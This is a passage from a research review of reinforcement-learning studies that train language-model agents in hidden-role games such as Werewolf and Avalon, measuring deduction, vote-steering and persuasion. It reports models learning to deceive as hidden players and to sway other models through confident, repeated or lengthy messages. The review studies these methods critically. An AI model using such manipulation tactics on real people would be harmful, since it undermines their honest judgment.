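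Much of that gain may have little to do with finding spies. Training only on tic-tac-toe raised the same success rates to 33 and 21 percent. The 1.5B model's starting rate of 2 percent is so low that it probably had trouble following the game at all, and practice at almost any game could have helped. For the 7B model, training on Who's the Spy was only 4 points better than training on tic-tac-toe, well within the margin of error. (A related game by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, avoids the win reward and instead rewards correct votes for the spy and outputs that attract little suspicion.)

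A competition result also supports warm starts. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest that included six-player Mafia. One team added a memory and deduction layer to its model, and the win rate fell from 25 to 16.7 percent. After supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's play, the same design won 45 percent of its games. The experiment used no reinforcement learning, but it suggests that small models need to learn the form of competent play before they can benefit from anything more elaborate.

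**Repeated deals** reduce the noise from lucky roles and seats. He and colleagues' lighter runs, which used 18 deals per update instead of 36, remained stable but ended about 6 points below the main run. These runs also let new games start before the previous update had finished, so having fewer deals may not fully explain the lower result. Nobody has reported the same training with unmatched deals.

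Opponent strength matters because GRPO needs a mixture of wins and losses. Gemma beat the untrained models most of the time but still lost often. Self-play made equal progress for 40 updates, so the early gains did not depend on having Gemma as the opponent. A fixed opponent may matter more later, when it can keep the model from drifting into text that wins only against itself.

An opponent's mistakes can also inflate a win rate. In the final stage of the *MINDGAMES* contest, 50.3 percent of Mafia games contained at least one error, such as an illegal move or an attempt to protect a player who was already out. The organizers warn that the rankings partly reward players for surviving other players' errors. Training only on results rewards a model for exploiting such errors, so a higher win rate against a weak or careless opponent doesn't necessarily mean better deduction.

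Changing roles seems a less likely explanation for the lack of steady improvement. He et al. trained one model to play both sides of three games, and it improved on both sides. In Zhang et al.'s fixed-role Avalon runs, three of the four roles still failed to improve steadily.

No experiment isolates these differences. He and colleagues always started reinforcement learning from the imitation model, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat their six-game experiment with a warm start or describe one with exactly matched deals. The most useful missing test would run GRPO on the untrained Qwen3-4B with the same 36 deals, eight playouts and opponent, then compare whole teams on the same 360 games. If the result came close to 81 percent, the warm start would be mostly a convenience. If training stalled, wins and losses alone would be enough to train only a model that can already play reasonably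 well.

The twelve successful single-seat runs are good evidence that, after imitation learning, a reward based only on the game's result can be enough to train an agent, at least to win the games it trained on against a fixed opponent. The six-game curves show that a simpler setup can fail, but they are too noisy to show that the reward caused the failure.

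## How much better trained players name the hidden player

A team can win more games without getting better at identifying the hidden players, so several studies also measured how often players guess or vote correctly. Their results are hard to compare because the studies used different measures and a random guess is more likely to be right in some games than in others.

### Measures and chance levels

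The most direct measure is the share of votes cast against hidden players. In a six-player game with two werewolves, a villager who votes at random for one of the other five players picks a werewolf 40 percent of the time on the first day, or 50 percent if another villager died in the night. In a five-player game with one hidden player, a random vote by one of the other players is correct 25 percent of the time.

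In Among Us, the polls before and between messages measure the **probability that crewmates assign to the true imposter**. At a typical first meeting, one crewmate is dead and each surviving crewmate has three suspects, so a crewmate without evidence should assign the imposter a probability of 1/3.

**Exact role match** measures how often a player correctly names another player's exact role. Common roles can inflate the average. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester, who wins by being voted out. Players correctly identified Villagers 83.5 percent of the time but Jesters only 25.1 percent of the time, about as often as if they had picked one of the four roles at random.

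**F1** scores a list of suspects:

F1 = 2 × correct names / (names on the list + actual werewolves)

A perfect list scores 1, and both missing werewolves and wrongly accused villagers lower the score. The chance level depends on the length of the list. For a villager facing five others, two of them werewolves, random lists score as follows:

| Names on the list | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 |
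| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 5 (everyone) | 0.57 |

A model can raise its F1 score just by accusing more players, because accusing everyone scores better than naming the right number of suspects at random. Accuracy on teams has a similar flaw. In five-player Avalon, a model that calls everyone good is right about three of the five players, or 60 percent, without identifying either evil player.

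### Among Us

Sarkar and colleagues report one of the largest gains in accuracy at naming the hidden player. Training raised their 1.5-billion-parameter model from 0.20 to 0.62 and their 7-billion-parameter model from 0.22 to 0.65. Size mattered little, since a model with only 169 million parameters reached 0.60. A crewmate would score 0.20 by choosing evenly among five options, the four living players (itself included) and abstaining, so the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model had not ruled itself out.

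These gains came from the listening loss alone, without reinforcement learning. The untrained model wrote the messages in the training games, which contained little information, so the trained models must have relied mostly on what they saw while moving around. The figures therefore show that a small model can learn to interpret the game's observations, but little about how well it follows an argument.

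### Rewarding correct guesses

Xu and colleagues gave only a small reward for accuracy, +1 for voting for a Werewolf and −1 for voting for anyone else. Zhang and colleagues, whose six-game experiment had rewarded only wins, made accuracy the main reward in a later set of experiments. At certain points the model states its beliefs in a fixed format, and the game engine compares them with the real roles. It scores a guessed set of werewolves by F1 and guessed roles by exact match. The reward is the average score over the guesses in an episode.

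In the simplest experiment, the model reads part of a game's transcript and guesses each player's team in Avalon, or which players are werewolves in Werewolf. It doesn't have to persuade anyone, and the reward depends only on its own answer.

| Model | Avalon, early to late in training | Werewolf, early to late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
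| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | placeholder | 0.29 → 0.38 |

Zhang and colleagues call their Avalon curve for DeepSeek-7B a placeholder, so it should not count as evidence. In early runs, the model's accuracy on good players traded off against its ability to find evil ones. The team had not finished the replacement run, which used a plain accuracy reward.

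Every other model improved. The researchers repeated the Werewolf experiment, and four runs with different random seeds gained 20.2, 17.4, 35.7 and 14.8 percentage points. The answers did not get consistently longer, so the models were not earning reward by writing more.

The Werewolf scores may still overstate the improvement. In a six-player game, naming one player at random would score close to GLM-4-9B's starting 0.29, and naming three or four at random would score close to its final 0.50. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many suspects the models named, so some of the gain could come from naming more players.

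Better evidence comes from tracking Qwen2.5-7B's guesses as a game goes on. In Werewolf, training raised its F1 from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day, from 0.38 to 0.68 on the second, and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. Before training, the model did worse as evidence accumulated, and afterwards it did better. The pattern was similar in Avalon, where F1 rose by 13 points on the first mission (0.58 to 0.71), 37 on the second (0.48 to 0.85), and 39 on the third (0.41 to 0.80). A model that had only learned the answer format should have improved about equally at every stage. Naming more players could explain a little of the Werewolf pattern, because accusing everyone scores better once few innocent players are left, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

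The same kind of guess then became part of the reward in full games. In six-player Werewolf, the score for role guesses rose from about 0.05 to 0.70. Even one random name would score 0.27, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer at the start. Some of the gain therefore comes from learning to give usable answers.

### The Assassin

The Assassin's steady improvement in the Avalon runs that rewarded only wins may also come from more accurate guesses. Its last decision is to guess which of the three good players is Merlin, and a correct guess wins a game that evil would otherwise lose. The win reward is therefore almost a reward for naming the right player. The Assassin's other messages had little effect on the reward, which probably explains why they became so short.

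Zhang and colleagues conclude from the rising reward that the Assassin learned to identify Merlin. This is the most natural reading, but they don't report the share of correct guesses, and the reward would also rise if the evil team made more missions fail. Merlin was also a fixed pretrained model, so the Assassin may have learned to recognize Merlin from that particular model's behavior.

### Reading games between people

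Two studies tested models on recorded games between human players. One, by Wu and colleagues, used 300 nine-player games and asked each model to vote from a villager's seat at the start of every day's voting. They put the chance of finding a werewolf by random guessing at 3/8, and a particular special role at 1/8. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about as well as chance at finding werewolves, but better with Seers and Witches, who often announce their roles. Human players voted most accurately, followed by the Thinker, the separately trained strategy network. The Thinker's accuracy rose from day to day, while that of the GPT models tended to fall. The trained and untrained Qwen2.5-7B differed in much the same way.

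Ye and colleagues kept 51 expert games out of their training data and compared models with the people who had played them, over 484 votes and 5,130 guesses about players' identities:

| Player | Votes on werewolves | F1 on werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 66.5% | 0.552 |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 0.587 |
| After imitation | 71.1% | 0.734 |
| After imitation and KTO | 73.8% | 0.734 |
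| Humans | 76.7% | 0.742 |

In a nine-player game with three werewolves, a player who accuses all eight others gets an F1 score of about 0.55, the same as the untrained model. Imitation training raised F1 almost to the human level. KTO, the stage that learned from labeled responses, did not raise it further. KTO raised voting accuracy by 2.7 points, but with 484 votes, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

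### Votes in full games

He and colleagues rewarded wins but not correct votes, yet the majority side's votes became much more accurate. The table follows Qwen3-4B through training. Spyfall and Chameleon are the held-out games in which players vote on suspects. In Chameleon, four Citizens know a secret word that the Chameleon does not, and each player gives a one-word clue before the vote.

| | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
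|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on a hidden player, trained games | 41% | 63% | 82% | 91% |
| Votes on a hidden player, held-out games | 38% | 47% | 64% | 65% |
| Majority speeches that call for a vote | 2% | 8% | 32% | 14% |
| Near-copies of earlier speeches | 19% | 19% | 43% | 24% |

A random first vote is correct 40 to 50 percent of the time in Werewolf, 40 percent in Undercover and 25 percent in Insider, or about 37 percent on average. The untrained model's 41 percent is therefore hardly better than random. In the two held-out games, a random first vote is correct about 30 percent of the time on average.

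All ten lighter runs ended between 76 and 82 percent on trained games, which confirms the gain there. On held-out games they ended between 44 and 62 percent, and one run ended below the 47 percent it had after imitation.

Villagers also voted together more often. They all chose the same player in 35 percent of Werewolf rounds after imitation and in 64 percent after 180 updates. In the lighter runs, the share rose to between 57 and 76 percent.

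### The gains on one scale

A fair baseline is the best score a player could get while ignoring all the evidence. The last column below shows each model's score before and after training, on a scale from that baseline (0 percent) to a perfect score (100 percent). The baselines assume that nobody has died yet, except in Among Us, and the two baselines for He and colleagues are approximate.

| Test | Baseline | Before | After | Distance from baseline to perfect |
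|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among Us, 1.5B model | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.62 | −20% → 43% |
| Avalon teams, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.78 | −13% → 45% |
| Werewolf F1, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.65 | −26% → 18% |
| Werewolf F1, human games, Qwen2.5-72B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 2% → 42% |
| Votes, trained games, Qwen3-4B at 180 updates | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 6% → 71% |
| Votes, held-out games, Qwen3-4B at 180 updates | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 11% → 49% |

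None of the untrained models did much better than a player who ignores the evidence, and three did worse. Raw gains therefore somewhat overstate the benefit of training, since part of the improvement only brings models up to that baseline. The highest score comes from full games in which the trained model played every member of the team, so the players could also help one another.

### Inference, coordination or verbal habits?

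**Better inference** is the only one of these explanations that easily fits the transcript tests. In those tests, the model has no teammates and cannot change what anyone says, so coordination can't help it. Its gains also grow on later days, which suggests that it learned to combine evidence. In He and colleagues' experiment, the best sign of inference is the rise in Spyfall and Chameleon, because neither game has a Seer or anyone else on the majority side who knows for certain who the hidden player is.

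In Chameleon, Citizens gave the secret word itself as their clue 20 percent of the time after training, up from 5 percent after imitation. This can make the Chameleon easier to spot, but it also reveals the word, and a caught Chameleon still wins by naming it. Some of the Citizens' extra accuracy may therefore have done little to help them win.

Better coordination explains more of the gain in Werewolf, though agreement alone cannot raise the average share of votes cast for werewolves. If four villagers all copy one random guess with a 40 percent chance of being right, on average 40 percent of their votes still go to werewolves. They win more often only because their votes are no longer split.

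Sharing private information raises the average accuracy of votes. Suppose that nobody died in the first night, the Seer announces what she found, and the village believes her. There is a 2/5 chance that she found a werewolf. Otherwise she has cleared a villager, and a random pick among the remaining four players is right half the time. If everyone follows her, their votes hit a werewolf 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 percent of the time, even though nobody has learned to recognize a suspicious speech. The Seers trained by He and colleagues announced their checks more often after reinforcement learning, in 63 percent of speeches after 180 updates compared with 35 percent after imitation.

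Zhang and colleagues' nine-player runs also point to coordination. The accuracy of role guesses rose early and then fluctuated, while the village's win rate kept rising to at least 95 percent, so something other than better guesses must have produced the later wins.

The trained players did more than copy each other. Between 180 and 240 updates, near-copies and calls for a vote both became much rarer, but the share of votes in the trained games that went to hidden players still rose from 82 to 91 percent. By then the model was using more stock phrases, such as "I'm leaning toward" followed by a name, which may have been enough to align the votes.

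He and colleagues found that trained players' votes on hidden players also became more accurate against nine models other than Gemma, except in Undercover, where they were already about 90 percent accurate after imitation. Habits peculiar to Gemma therefore can't explain most of the gain, although a model that has played thousands of games against Gemma might recognize how it phrases a lie without following the argument.

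Habits that many language models share are harder to rule out. Wu and colleagues noticed that their AI werewolves tended to act as a group, such as by all voting for the same player. Other AI players often missed this, but people found it suspicious. A trained model could learn to spot such patterns and still be poor at identifying the hidden roles of human players.

The tests on human games don't settle whether reinforcement learning itself makes players better at naming the hidden player. The Thinker learned from 18,800 human games before its reinforcement learning, and Wu and colleagues don't separate the effects of the two stages. Ye and colleagues do, but their F1 gain came entirely from imitating the same group of experts who played the test games. A more direct test would take one of Zhang and colleagues' models, trained only to guess roles in games between language models, and score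 it on human transcripts before and after that training.

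## Rewarding persuasion

Sarkar and colleagues rewarded Among Us crewmates for changing one another's beliefs, but most of the improvement came from better listening. Two later groups focused training on influence. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Zheng Zhang and colleagues rewarded a speech based on the reply it was likely to get from the next player. Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues trained models to guess roles and also rewarded messages based on how the other players then voted.

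### A reward for the next player's reply

In a Stackelberg competition, a model from economics, one player (the leader) commits to an action, and another (the follower) sees it and responds. A leader who can predict the follower's responses chooses the action that will lead to the response most favorable to the leader. Zheng Zhang and colleagues model every speech this way, with the current speaker as leader and the next speaker as follower.

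Training on a speech takes four steps:

1. **Draft.** A large commercial model, such as Gemini-2.5-Flash, writes the speech.
2. **Goals.** The same model writes three replies it would like the next player to give and three it would not, all in that player's voice.
3. **Rewriting.** A small model called the Refiner, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, writes eight new versions of the draft.
4. **Scoring.** A frozen Qwen2.5-72B, called the Measurer, reads the game up to and including each version. It then computes how likely the next player would be to give each of the six replies.

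The reward for a version u is

R(u) = Σ log P(desired reply | u) − Σ log P(undesired reply | u)

with each sum running over three replies. As an invented example, suppose one version makes every desired reply twice as likely as another version does, and every undesired reply half as likely. Its reward is higher by 6 × log 2, or about 4.2. GRPO then makes the versions with above-average rewards more likely. Any exact sentence is very improbable, and a long one more so, but this affects all eight versions alike and cancels out when GRPO compares them.

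Unlike the Among Us reward, this method compares a message with others the speaker could have sent at the same moment. However, the listener is simulated, so no player replies during training, and the reward does not depend on votes. The researchers argue that a message's influence on the next speaker carries through the rest of the discussion, and they call this influence a "first-order approximation" of the message's effect on the result.

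After training, the Refiner rewrites each draft once, without the list of replies or the Measurer. In one Werewolf game, the Seer had found that Player 5 was a Werewolf. In the 21-word draft, she announced this and called for a vote. In the 73-word rewrite, she mentioned neither her role nor the check, which was her best evidence, so her identity stayed hidden from the Werewolves. Instead, she said that Player 5 had been suspiciously quick to agree with Player 4 the day before, then asked Player 3, whom she had already cleared, for an opinion. Player 3 promised to vote with her.

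A player may reply favorably without having been persuaded. In an Avalon example from the same study, the Minion argues for a mission team that includes him, and the next speaker, the Assassin, agrees. The Assassin is the Minion's partner, so he had good reason to approve the team anyway.

### What the Refiner added

In the main test, the researchers added the Refiner to existing agents. They ran 500 matches of each game and drew every player at random from a pool of six kinds of agent, so a refined player usually had unrefined teammates. The table shows win rates without and with the Refiner. Strategist is an Avalon agent that writes strategies as code and searches among them.

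| Game and agent | Majority side | Hidden side |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, ReAct | 17.5% → 22.6% | 79.0% → 82.1% |
| Werewolf, LSPO | 24.9% → 29.1% | 72.8% → 84.2% |
| Avalon, ReAct | 70.5% → 73.1% | 16.0% → 30.9% |
| Avalon, Strategist | 77.6% → 78.5% | 27.0% → 35.2% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf, ReAct | 56.1% → 61.7% | 40.0% → 39.6% |
| One Night Ultimate Werewolf, tactic policy of Jin and colleagues | 54.2% → 55.2% | 47.4% → 50.6% |

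Eleven of the twelve figures rose, so the Refiner probably helps in general. Most individual gains are too small to be sure of, since each agent filled only about 170 hidden-side seats in Werewolf and in Avalon. Two gains exceed twice their standard error: 14.9 points for ReAct as evil in Avalon and 11.4 points for LSPO as a Werewolf.

The One Night Ultimate Werewolf rows may have their sides reversed. In the study's overall win rates for that game, the hidden side's results count for about four fifths, although only one player in five is a Werewolf.

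The gains were larger when a whole team used the Refiner against a team of plain ReAct players. In Werewolf, the village's win rate rose from 18 to 52 percent. In Avalon, the evil team's win rate rose from 16 to 50 percent, while the good team's stayed at 72 percent. Each figure comes from 50 games, but a second set of matches gave similar results (52, 46 and 74 percent).

The researchers used the same kind of match to test parts of the reward. These figures average the win rates on the two sides:

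| Reward used to train the Refiner | Werewolf | Avalon | One Night Ultimate Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Refiner | 49% | 44% | 48% |
| Undesired replies only | 49% | 46% | 47% |
| Desired replies only | 64% | 58% | 60% |
| Both | 70% | 61% | 61% |

Rewarding desired replies alone gave 15 of the 21 points gained in Werewolf, 14 of 17 in Avalon and 12 of 13 in One Night Ultimate Werewolf. The remaining differences could be due to chance. Penalizing undesired replies alone did almost nothing. One likely reason is that there are countless bad replies, and making three of them less likely does not lead the next player toward a good one. The logarithm also gives the same credit for making a reply ten times rarer whether that reply was likely or already negligible.

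Training improved win rates much more than prompting did. When an untrained Qwen2.5-7B or Gemini rewrote the drafts with a prompt to make them more persuasive, the average win rate rose by only 1 to 4 points, compared with 14 to 20 points for the trained Refiner in the same series of tests. The Refiner also benefited from starting with Gemini's drafts. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to write whole speeches by itself, it performed only as well as unrefined Gemini.

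There is also direct evidence that the replies changed. Zheng Zhang and colleagues took 500 exchanges from Werewolf matches and compared the next player's actual reply with the three desired ones. Cosine similarity, which is higher when two texts are closer in meaning, rose from 0.53 before training to 0.65, 0.71 and 0.73 after successive passes through the data. Gemini wrote the actual replies and Qwen supplied the rewards, so the Refiner had not merely learned to raise the Measurer's scores. Similarity is a loose measure of agreement, though, because a reply that disputes an accusation can share most of its words with one that accepts it.

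Messages also got longer during training. The researchers think the Refiner adds rhetorical detail to increase its reward, and they suggest a length penalty. They did not compare the refined speeches with equally long unrefined ones, so some of the gain could come from length.

### Two tests with real votes

Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues tested influence in two smaller tasks where other models really did vote.

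In the first, the trained model plays the Minion in One Night Ultimate Werewolf. The Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf does. It picks an innocent player as its target and joins the discussion. The researchers let it choose because an assigned target might not be a believable suspect. The reward depends on how many other players vote for the target and how many don't vote for the Werewolf.

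In the Avalon task, the other players vote on a proposed mission team before and after the trained model makes one public statement for or against it. The model is rewarded for getting the intended result in the second vote, and receives an additional reward for votes that moved in the intended direction.

The table gives gains in percentage points from the first 20 training steps to the last 20:

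| Model | Minion: votes for its target | Minion: votes that avoid the Werewolf | Minion: wins | Avalon: intended result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 28.7 | 36.5 | 48.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8 | 12.2 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 10.6 |

The Minion could get more votes for its target without persuading anyone, by choosing a player whom the others already suspect. The share of votes that avoid the Werewolf is better evidence of persuasion, because the Minion's choice of target does not change who the Werewolf is. The other players' models never changed, so a lasting fall in votes for the Werewolf must come from the Minion's behavior. The fall is large for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but small enough to leave doubt for the other three models.

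The ranking of the models is also uncertain. Four Minion runs with Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.5, 7.0, 26.3 and 10.9 points in target votes. With that much variation between runs of one model, a single run of each is not enough to show that DeepSeek-7B learns to steer votes better than Qwen2.5-7B.

The Avalon gains were more even, perhaps because the task is simpler. In Avalon the model has to influence a yes-or-no vote on a known team, whereas the Minion has to choose a suspect and make the accusation believable.

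Comparing votes before and after a message gives each voter a baseline, but some votes change by chance. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed days of seven-player Werewolf from saved states without changing any text. Between 14 and 16 percent of the votes still changed, because the model behind the players can answer the same prompt differently. If four Avalon players each changed their vote by chance 15 percent of the time, at least one would do so in 48 percent of rounds. A single changed vote is therefore weak evidence of persuasion. But random changes shouldn't increasingly favor the speaker's side during training, so they don't explain the steady improvement.

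### One reward for reading and influence

For full games, Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues combined influence with correct role guesses. A simplified form of their reward is

R = a × reading + b × influence + c × useful events − d × format errors − e × leaks

where the letters a to e are weights.

- **Reading** is the score for role guesses described in the previous section.
- **Influence** measures whether later votes and other decisions follow the direction the speaker intended. For villagers in Werewolf, it counts when other players follow the speaker toward voting out a werewolf. For werewolves, it counts when villagers suspect one another or avoid voting for a werewolf.
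- **Useful events** include voting out an opponent, protecting a teammate and choosing a good mission team.
- The **format penalty** applies to output that the game engine can't read.
- The **leak penalty** applies when a player illegally reveals hidden information in public, such as what it privately knows about the teams.

These are the runs mentioned earlier, in which one model played a whole side against fixed opponents. The reward did not include winning, so the researchers treat the win rate as a separate check.

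| Game | Trained side's win rate | Influence score |
|---|---|---|
| Six-player Werewolf | about 25% → nearly 100% | about 0.10 → above 0.60 |
| Nine-player Werewolf | about 10% → 95–100% | rose to about 0.70 |
| Avalon | near 0% → 65–75% | rose to nearly 1.0 |

These gains in win rate are among the largest from any training method for these games, and far above what random voting could achieve. It is less clear that they reflect better persuasion. When the same model plays all the villagers, each villager has to convince copies of itself. The copies may develop private conventions, which would raise the influence score without making them more convincing to anyone else.

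The win rate is also not fully independent of the reward, because the village wins Werewolf by removing all the werewolves, and the reward is given for voting out each one.

The researchers did not report full-game runs with only the reading reward or only the influence reward, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The closest evidence is their prompting experiment with untrained models, mentioned earlier.

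### Persuasive and wrong

The table gives the village's win rate in Werewolf when the prompt asked for written beliefs about roles, a plan to influence the others, both or neither:

| Model | Neither | Beliefs only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
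| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Planning how to influence other players helped four of the models slightly or moderately, even without written beliefs. Qwen3-4B dropped to 12 percent with planning alone, but reached 34 percent, its best result, when it also wrote down its beliefs. If each figure comes from about 100 games, the drop could be due to chance, but the difference between 12 and 34 percent is almost certainly real.

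A simple calculation shows how better persuasion can hurt. Suppose the village sometimes votes out whomever a certain villager accuses, and otherwise picks a werewolf 40 percent of the time. The villager then becomes more persuasive, and the village follows the accusation 70 percent of the time instead of 30:

| How often the accusation is right | Village removes a werewolf, following 30% of the time | Following 70% of the time |
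|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 54% |
| 25% | 35.5% | 29.5% |

Influence helps only if the speaker is right more often than the group would be without the speech. A villager who repeats a werewolf's accusation can easily be right less often than that.

The Minion doesn't have this problem, since it knows who the Werewolf is. In the combined reward, the game engine's knowledge of the roles solves it for villagers during training, because getting others to vote for an innocent player earns no influence reward. The Stackelberg reward has no such check. The drafting model decides which replies are desirable, so if it suspects the wrong player, the Refiner earns its reward by spreading the mistake. The village's large gains with the Refiner suggest that Gemini's suspicions were usually good enough, or that agreeing on a target was worth more than the occasional mistake. (Whether such rewards also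 encourage deliberate falsehood is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### Evidence, confidence or repetition?

The vote-steering results show that training changed what the model said and that other players then voted differently, but not which feature of the messages was responsible. Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and list evidence, clearer rhetoric, repetition, confidence, and quirks of the particular models that received the messages as possible explanations. Experiments on untrained models give some idea of which are plausible.

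Accusations are probably more persuasive when the speaker sounds confident. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 40 open-weight models 1,224 accusations and suspicions from Werewolf games. Each model took the place of a village player and reported how far the message moved its beliefs, on a scale from −3 (toward villager) to +3 (toward werewolf). Direct accusations from villagers raised suspicion of the target by 0.98 on average, while more tentative statements raised it by 0.49. For werewolves, the figures were 0.74 and 0.30. Evidence may explain some of the difference between direct and tentative statements, since players with good evidence are more likely to accuse someone outright.

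Trust in the speaker also mattered. Accusations from players the listener already trusted moved suspicion by 0.94 if the speaker was a villager and 0.96 if the speaker was a werewolf. Accusing someone also tended to make the accuser look more innocent. A reward for influence could therefore teach a model to accuse firmly and early, whether or not it has learned anything. Larger models were better at resisting speakers they distrusted. When a distrusted werewolf accused someone, suspicion among models with at least 30 billion parameters moved slightly the other way, by −0.12.

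Wording alone seems to matter little. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues rewrote one player's speeches in simpler or richer English, or more bluntly or warmly, while keeping the claims, reasons and degree of certainty the same. Over 4,335 replays, including unchanged controls, the rewrites had no detectable effect on trust, and no effect on votes remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All the players ran on a single DeepSeek model, so other listeners might react differently. If the result holds more widely, the trained speakers' gains must come mainly from what they assert, how firmly, or at what length, rather than from better vocabulary or manners.

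**Length and repetition** can persuade models without adding any argument. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had one model try to change another's answer to a question, outside any game. They varied the text that accompanied the argument:

| Text sent with the argument | Listener adopted the persuader's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
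| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the same question | 32.4% |

Padding persuaded listeners almost as well as reasoning did, and repetition persuaded them better. Content still mattered, because reasoning that didn't fit the argument was less persuasive than no reasoning at all. Listeners that reasoned before answering were harder to talk out of a correct answer.

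This makes the Refiner's longer speeches harder to interpret. In the Minion task, all four repeat runs of Qwen2.5-7B also produced longer messages. But length can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-7B gained 16.3 points in the Avalon task while its messages got shorter, and GLM-4-9B improved as a Minion with little change in length.

Li and colleagues' replay method could separate these causes. Researchers could edit a trained model's speech to remove its evidence, soften its certainty, or replace its arguments with repetition of the same length, then replay the vote many times with each version. Nobody has yet reported doing this with trained players.

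Trained speakers probably do more than exploit the quirks of one listener. In *The Stackelberg Speaker*, the Refiner also improved results when the players ran on GPT-5 or Qwen3-14B, neither of which had supplied training drafts. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result outside these games. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained to persuade a fixed, larger Llama model, also became more persuasive to Mistral and Qwen models. Such speakers could still be learning to exploit a weakness that many language models share, such as giving too much weight to long or confident messages.

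## Tests on new opponents, new games and people

A trained speaker may have learned only to exploit the models it practiced with, and a trained listener may have learned only how one opponent phrases its lies. To find out, researchers have to test them against new opponents, in new games or with people.

### New opponents

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only against Gemma-3-27B, but also tested it against the newer Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows win rates for whole teams. Each figure pools 360 matches, half in the three games used in training and half in three new games.

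| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority side against Gemma | 26% | 44% | 61% | 66% |
| Majority side against Qwen3.8 | 31% | 41% | 57% | 54% |
| Hidden side against Gemma | 46% | 52% | 74% | 64% |
| Hidden side against Qwen3.8 | 27% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 36% |

In the first 180 updates of reinforcement learning, the majority side gained about 17 points against Gemma and 16 against Qwen3.8, so its improvement carried over almost completely to Qwen3.8. The hidden side gained 22 points against Gemma and nothing against Qwen3.8. Each figure has a standard error of two to three points, so a small gain against Qwen3.8 could have gone undetected, but a 22-point gain would have been visible. Imitation had helped the hidden side against both opponents.

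He and colleagues suggest that the model learned a kind of deception suited to Gemma. That is plausible, but the test was also harder for the hidden side. A hidden player had to convince new opponents, while a majority player mainly had to convince its teammates, who were copies of itself. An equally hard test for the majority side would also change its teammates.

Ye and colleagues also mixed teammates, filling the seats in 260 games of nine-player Werewolf at random from several models. MaKTO, their model trained on individually labeled responses, got the highest TrueSkill rating, which estimates each player's skill from team results. However, most of its rivals had again appeared in its training.

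Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues tested their nine-player Werewolf village, trained on role guesses and influence, against nine werewolf models, with 100 games for each:

| Werewolf model | Village wins | F1 of role guesses | Others follow the intended vote | Werewolves voted out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 0.64 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 94% | 0.64 | 63% | 85% |
| Qwen-Plus | 91% | 0.57 | 59% | 78% |
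| GLM-4-9B | 90% | 0.60 | 68% | 81% |
| Qwen-Max | 90% | 0.61 | 62% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 0.58 | 71% | 79% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 87% | 0.60 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 81% | 0.55 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72% | 0.52 | 58% | 62% |

The researchers did not report how the untrained model performs against the same nine opponents. It won only about 10 percent of games at the start of training, so the improvement is probably large, but readers can't tell from the table how much of it carried over to each opponent. Seven of the nine opponents are also Qwen models, and the village did worst against Kimi-K2.5, one of the other two.

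Every villager was again a copy of the same model. If the copies had developed private conventions during training, these would work just as well against new werewolves, who wouldn't know them. The F1 scores do not rule this out. If the game has three werewolves, as nine-player Werewolf usually does, accusing everyone would again score about 0.55, and two of the nine scores are no higher than that. But the researchers do not report how many suspects the villagers named, and if it was usually about three, a score of 0.6 would be well above the 0.38 expected by chance.

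Across the nine opponents, the village's win rate correlates at about 0.9 with the F1 of its role guesses and at about 0.5 with how often others followed its intended vote. This could mean accurate guesses matter more for winning than influence does. It could also mean clumsy werewolves are easier both to identify and to beat.

### How strong were the opponents?

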